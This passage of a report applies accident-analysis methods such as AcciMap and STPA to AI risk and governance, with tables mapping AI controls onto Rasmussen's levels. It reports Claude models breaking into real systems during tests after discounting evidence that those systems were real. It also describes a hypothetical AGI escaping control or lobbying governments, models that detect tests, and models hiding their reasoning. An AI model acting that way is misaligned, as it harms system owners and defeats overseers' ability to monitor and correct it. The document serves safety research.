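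This reply works if the analyst can find evidence from before the accident, and at Tempe there was plenty. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. Psychologists had shown decades earlier that people monitor reliable automation poorly. Uber's training included pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. The company therefore had good reason to expect a distracted operator to meet someone crossing the road, so the criticism of its decision to remove the second person does not depend on hindsight.

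Two analysts may also draw different maps of the same accident. AcciMap has no fixed list of causes, which makes it easy to use in a new industry but leaves the analyst to decide which actors to include, how to divide events into boxes and where to draw the arrows. Researchers can test reliability by giving several analysts the same evidence and measuring how far their maps agree, or by asking one analyst to repeat the work later. Agreement does not establish validity, because analysts with the same training could agree on the wrong causes.

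The "medium" rating that AcciMap received for both is a verbal judgement, not a measured rate of agreement. Stanton and colleagues wrote that most of the eight methods had little evidence of either, and they called for studies of both as investigators learned to use AcciMaps. They also proposed standard lists of actors and causes, and a guide to which kinds of event analysts should link. Researchers had already developed such lists for truck crashes and outdoor recreation. A shared list would let investigators combine maps from many accidents and count how often each factor occurs, but it could also lead them to overlook causes that aren't on it. That risk is greater for AI because investigators have few past accidents to draw on when compiling a list.

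### A partial map of the 2026 test incidents

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

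The table below, which is original to this report, illustrates how an analyst might start to map these incidents. It uses only the facts in the previous paragraph, and a blank means those facts do not establish a contribution at that level.

| Level | Published facts |
|---|---|
| Government | |
| Regulators and associations | |
| Company | |
| Management | |
| Staff | Test instructions described the setting as a simulation |
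| Work | A misconfiguration connected the models to the internet; the models discounted evidence that the systems were real; they broke into those systems |

Arrows would run from both the internet connection and the models' disregard of the evidence to the break-ins. The models could not have reached the outside systems without the connection, and they would presumably have stopped if they had acted on the evidence.

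The table puts the models at the level of the work, just as Stanton and colleagues placed Uber's automated car with the equipment, but an analyst could argue that a model that plans and acts belongs with the staff. To fill the empty rows, an investigator would need to know who approved the test setup, whether anyone had to confirm that it was isolated from the internet, what deadlines and budgets the testers faced, and whether any outside body set rules for such tests.

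## Mapping AI risks and controls onto the levels

An AcciMap starts from an accident, so safety scientists studying AI systems that nobody has built yet have had to imagine a system before asking how it could fail. Much of this work comes from the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) in Queensland, where Paul Salmon, Scott McLean, Gemma Read, Tony Carden and others study the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human cognitive tasks. Salmon also helped draw the AcciMap of the Uber crash.

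UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* divides the controls that AGI would need into three groups, based on where they act. The first group applies to designers and developers, so that they build safe systems. The second is built into the AI and includes common sense, morals and decision rules. The third applies to the wider system and includes regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and maintenance.

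A single category in this division can span several levels of Rasmussen's hierarchy. A developer is a company with its own executives, managers and staff, so a control on developers could be a law, a board's decision or a test that an engineer runs. Unlike his hierarchy, though, the division has a clear place for rules that the technology itself applies when it makes decisions.

### Breaking links in an imagined system

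*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical AGI called MILTON that would run the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. Its goals would be safety, efficiency, a cleaner environment and lower costs. The researchers drew three networks: one of the five main tasks in running the roads, one of 33 actors (from cyclists and insurers to MILTON itself), and one of 41 kinds of information.

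They then applied EAST Broken Links, one of the eight methods that Stanton and colleagues had compared on the Uber crash. An analyst takes each link in turn, supposes that a piece of information fails to arrive, and writes down the consequences. For example, if MILTON's crash data never reach vehicle manufacturers, the manufacturers can't use them to design safer cars. The analysis identified 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between actors. Of these, 183 affected safety and 132 affected efficiency, and a risk could count under both.

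MILTON might escape human control in 21 cases, often because its human controllers lack feedback. If they don't receive information about its plans, its behaviour or its reasons for a decision, they can't check these against what they programmed. McLean and colleagues conclude that the controllers need to know what the AI is aware of, as well as what is happening on the roads.

The total of 363 does not measure danger, because the researchers estimated neither the likelihood nor the severity of any risk, and dividing the information more finely would have given them more links to break. The method also covers only missing information, so researchers using it could overlook an AI that tells its controllers everything but has the wrong goal. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. They also write that the network of actors includes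 only links to and from MILTON, but they report 546 links, and MILTON could have at most 64 with 32 other actors. A designer could still use the study as a list of questions.

Salmon, Baber and colleagues combined the same method with Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes to study an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI. Work Domain Analysis, an idea from Rasmussen's earlier work, describes a system at several levels of abstraction, from its purposes down to its physical parts. In the Broken Nodes version, the analyst breaks the elements of that description instead of the links. Neither study is an AcciMap or sorts its risks by Rasmussen's six levels.

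The aircraft study suggested five categories of risk: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. According to Salmon and colleagues, existing defence design processes can manage most of the performance risks, but conventional safety management has never dealt with goal alignment or super-intelligence.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) would disagree with that last claim. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, they deny that AI is so novel that safety has to be reinvented for it, and they reject questions of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. They argue that familiar conditions for disaster are already widespread in the technology industry, such as constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news".

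The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An AI that pursues the wrong goal is an unfamiliar kind of fault, but a company may fail to catch it for well-known reasons. An analyst of the 2026 test incidents who followed only Kroll and colleagues' advice might explain the misconfigured internet connection well but neglect what the models did with it.

### STAMP: commands down, feedback up

For AI systems that already exist, several researchers have used STAMP, Nancy Leveson's accident model. Its basic unit is a loop in which a controller sends commands to the process below it, receives feedback, and chooses the next command using a process model, its picture of the process's current state. An error in the process model can cause an accident. At Texas City, the gauge misled operators about the liquid level in the tower by about 150 feet.

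Leveson arranges these loops in a control structure that runs from legislators down to equipment. She built on Rasmussen's hierarchy by adding a second one, so that one covers a system's development and the other its operation. This suits AI because the company that trains a model is often not the organisation that uses it. Leveson also influenced Rasmussen, who cited her 1995 work on risk analysis in his 1997 paper.

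Unlike an AcciMap, a control structure shows who should be giving commands and receiving feedback, so an analyst can draw one before anything goes wrong. The procedure for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA):

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. For each command, ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
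4. Work out why a controller might do any of these things.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposed STPA for the companies that build the most advanced models. Their safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert forecasting but no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a company's safeguards for an internal AI agent and listed hypothetical causes of failure, ranging from a software bug to security staff without the authority to enforce a shutdown. He accepts that another systematic method might have found them too. To show that the effort can be modest, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects in Google's services, and the company could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known of them earlier.

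*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) provides prompts to help analysts find ways that people could lose control of an AI. The AI can be either the controlled process or the controller. The paper examines one simple control loop and leaves out systems with several AI agents, AI that improves itself and arrangements with no single controller. It describes the method's use for AGI as an open question.

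Researchers have also used STAMP to find missing feedback in a much simpler system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that applies written legal rules to help caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. The city describes the tool in a public register of its algorithms. Eight people from the city's staff, its ombudsman's office and civil society organisations took part, and six of them annotated a map of the system. City staff added the politicians who approve the tool, and the civil society groups added routes for complaints that the register had left out.

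The researchers used these maps to analyse how Avola could go wrong. A caseworker might trust a wrong recommendation because the tool appears simply to apply the law. The citizen could complain, but if the city handled complaints one by one, nobody would see a pattern and ask the developer for a correction. Internal documents gave this worry some support, since staff who were asked how they measured errors had written that errors happened but were too marginal to quantify. De Troya and colleagues did not observe anyone wrongly losing benefits, so the study shows that a feedback channel is weak, but not how much harm results. An ombudsman's researcher also objected that the map showed systems, whereas the office's work concerned "the human interest".

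### A stress test of the NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tested whether an organisation could turn the framework into action, drawing on two ideas from Rasmussen. The first, from his 1985 work on abstraction, is that people must be able to describe what they are controlling, from its purpose to how it functions. The second, from his 1997 paper, is that managing risk depends on coordination between levels.

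The setting was a bank that lends to consumers. A language model, GPT-5.5, played four roles: an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the owner of the AI system. In each role it handled three difficult cases, involving either a conventional model that scores loan applicants or an AI assistant that helps staff assess them. Five runs of each combination produced 120 responses, which a language model scored.

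Every response showed an understanding of the role and turned the framework into suitable local work. The scorer then judged whether that work improved the organisation's ability to see, decide on or correct a problem. All 30 enterprise executive responses met this standard, compared with 18 for line executives, six for middle managers and three for system owners. Only 22 of the 120 responses offered a convincing way to reduce risk: 17 for the scoring model and five for the assistant. None of the 20 responses about staff gradually relying too much on the assistant offered one, although most described the problem well.

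Simons and Broniatowski attribute the gap between roles to differences in authority, since the people closest to the problem often cannot order a correction. This is plausible and fits Rasmussen's account of vertical integration. However, their scoring rewarded responses for reaching someone with authority, which executives already have, so part of the gap follows from the scoring. No real staff took part, and the researchers say the test doesn't predict how staff would behave.

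### A table of controls for late 2026

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that AI research has only begun to draw on system safety literature. A search of preprints found no mapping of AI controls onto Rasmussen's six levels, though journals may contain one. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, by researchers at MIT, collects 831 proposed measures from 13 documents but sorts them by type, such as governance or technical security, rather than by who is responsible.

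At the government level, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

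Information on incidents comes from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Information on companies' internal controls comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 companies' frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of testing. The entries for staff come from Mylius's hypothetical analysis.

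The assignment of entries to levels is the author's own. An asterisk marks an entry whose content is also the author's.

| Level | Controller | Control | Feedback | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | White House, Commerce Department | Export controls, voluntary framework | Access to models before release | Companies can't tell when a voluntary step will become compulsory* |
| Regulators and associations | NIST, bodies that collect incident reports* | Voluntary guidance, first reporting requirements | News articles, voluntary reports | Databases miss incidents that nobody discloses |
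| Company | Board and executives* | Safety framework | Internal audit | 7 of 12 companies scored zero for internal audit |
| Management | Risk committees and officers | Decisions to release or hold back a model | Risk tracking and reports | The median score for management-level risk committees was zero |
| Staff | Safety teams, human reviewers | Checks on an AI's output, shutdown | Alerts from monitoring* | Staff may lack authority to enforce a shutdown |
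| Work | AI models and agents* | Technical safeguards | Tests before release | More models can distinguish a test from real use |

The company scores date from December 2025 and measure what the frameworks contain, so a company may run audits that it hasn't described. The weak scores in the middle of the table still matter, because staff reports have to pass through management to reach executives. Further up, developers have the fullest records of their own incidents but little incentive to share what they find. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

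The Commerce Department acted quickly in June 2026 because it could use a power it already had. This does not fit Rasmussen's expectation that government responds slowest, but his estimate of 6 to 10 years was for writing rules that tell companies in advance what they must do.

### Which kind of hazard is AI?

Rasmussen wanted researchers to study one control structure for each well-bounded category of hazard, so a single table for all of general-purpose AI is already a departure from his method. He distinguished three categories by how often accidents happen and how much damage each one does. On his logarithmic chart, the accepted frequency f falls in proportion as the loss m grows:

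f × m ≈ constant

Society therefore accepts an accident that is ten times as damaging only about a tenth as often. The way to find out what is safe also differs by category. The AI examples in the last column are the author's.

| Accidents | Rasmussen's examples | How people learn what is safe | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | Injuries at work | Statistics on past accidents | Faulty advice that costs a user money |
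| Infrequent and medium-sized | Ferry and train accidents, hotel fires | Analysis of the latest accident | A fatal crash of an automated car |
| Very rare and very large | Nuclear meltdowns, runaway chemical plants | Prediction of how defences could fail | A lasting loss of control over AI systems |

General-purpose AI spans all three hazard categories, because the same model can give financial advice and run code on a company's network. The largest hazards are the hardest to categorize. Their potential damage calls for predicting accidents in advance, but the ways an AI agent could cause harm are much less clearly bounded than those of a nuclear plant. They are closer in this respect to the hazards of a construction site, Rasmussen's example of a poorly defined source of danger.

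Defence in depth also depends on independent safeguards that staff can test, and both conditions are difficult to meet with AI. If a developer uses one copy of a model to check another, the two may have the same weakness. A test also provides less assurance when the model can tell that it is being tested.

Rasmussen wrote that a company with many hazards in its workplace would need a set of strategies, and that decision makers at all levels would have to agree on what the hazards were. An analyst could therefore draw one control structure for AI agents with network access and another for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The upper levels of the two structures would overlap heavily, because a company usually makes one decision to release a model, and that decision covers every hazard.

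### When the controller is an AI

Rasmussen's controllers are human decision makers. Some people who work on AI safety argue that this assumption undermines most existing controls. Their argument has five steps:

1. Until now, people have made the decisions in the systems that societies try to keep safe.
2. Societies have therefore built their controls around human characteristics, using fines, prison, pay and social approval.
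3. AI agents also make decisions and act on them, so they join people as decision makers.
4. AI agents differ from people, and the prospect of prison or disapproval is unlikely to deter them reliably.
5. Existing controls are therefore inadequate, and every part of society needs additional ones designed for AI.

The third step is sound for AI agents that choose their own actions. The second is only partly true, because a locked door or an unknown password stops an intruder regardless of motive. Any agent also needs information and some means of acting, and people can restrict both. An AI without network access can't break into an outside system, whether or not it cares about the law.

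The conclusion also overlooks developers and deployers, who can still lose money, customers or permission to operate even if a fine has no effect on a model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department could compel Anthropic to withdraw its models, so it did not need to influence the models themselves.

This reply works only while the person under the legal duty can see what the AI is doing and stop it. Employees at AI companies told Axios that some advanced models hid their reasoning, which makes it harder to see what they are doing. A developer also can't stop a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it. Penalties may still persuade a developer to take more care before release, but they can't restore control the developer has already lost.

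An AI might also influence the levels above it. McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON could lobby governments, persuade insurers to raise premiums or run social media campaigns to get human drivers off the road. Companies already lobby their regulators, and Rasmussen's map of shipping shows owners influencing legislators, but with MILTON the pressure would come from the process that the hierarchy exists to control.

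STAMP handles this more easily than Rasmussen's model because it lets Mylius, and Barrett and colleagues, treat an AI as a controller without assuming that it has human motives. Rasmussen's questions about whether a controller has suitable objectives, accurate information and the ability to act safely still apply to an AI. His question about commitment needs a different answer because budgets and bonuses can't secure an AI's commitment to safety. Developers have to train and test for that commitment, and an analyst should also identify who can overrule the AI if the developers fail.
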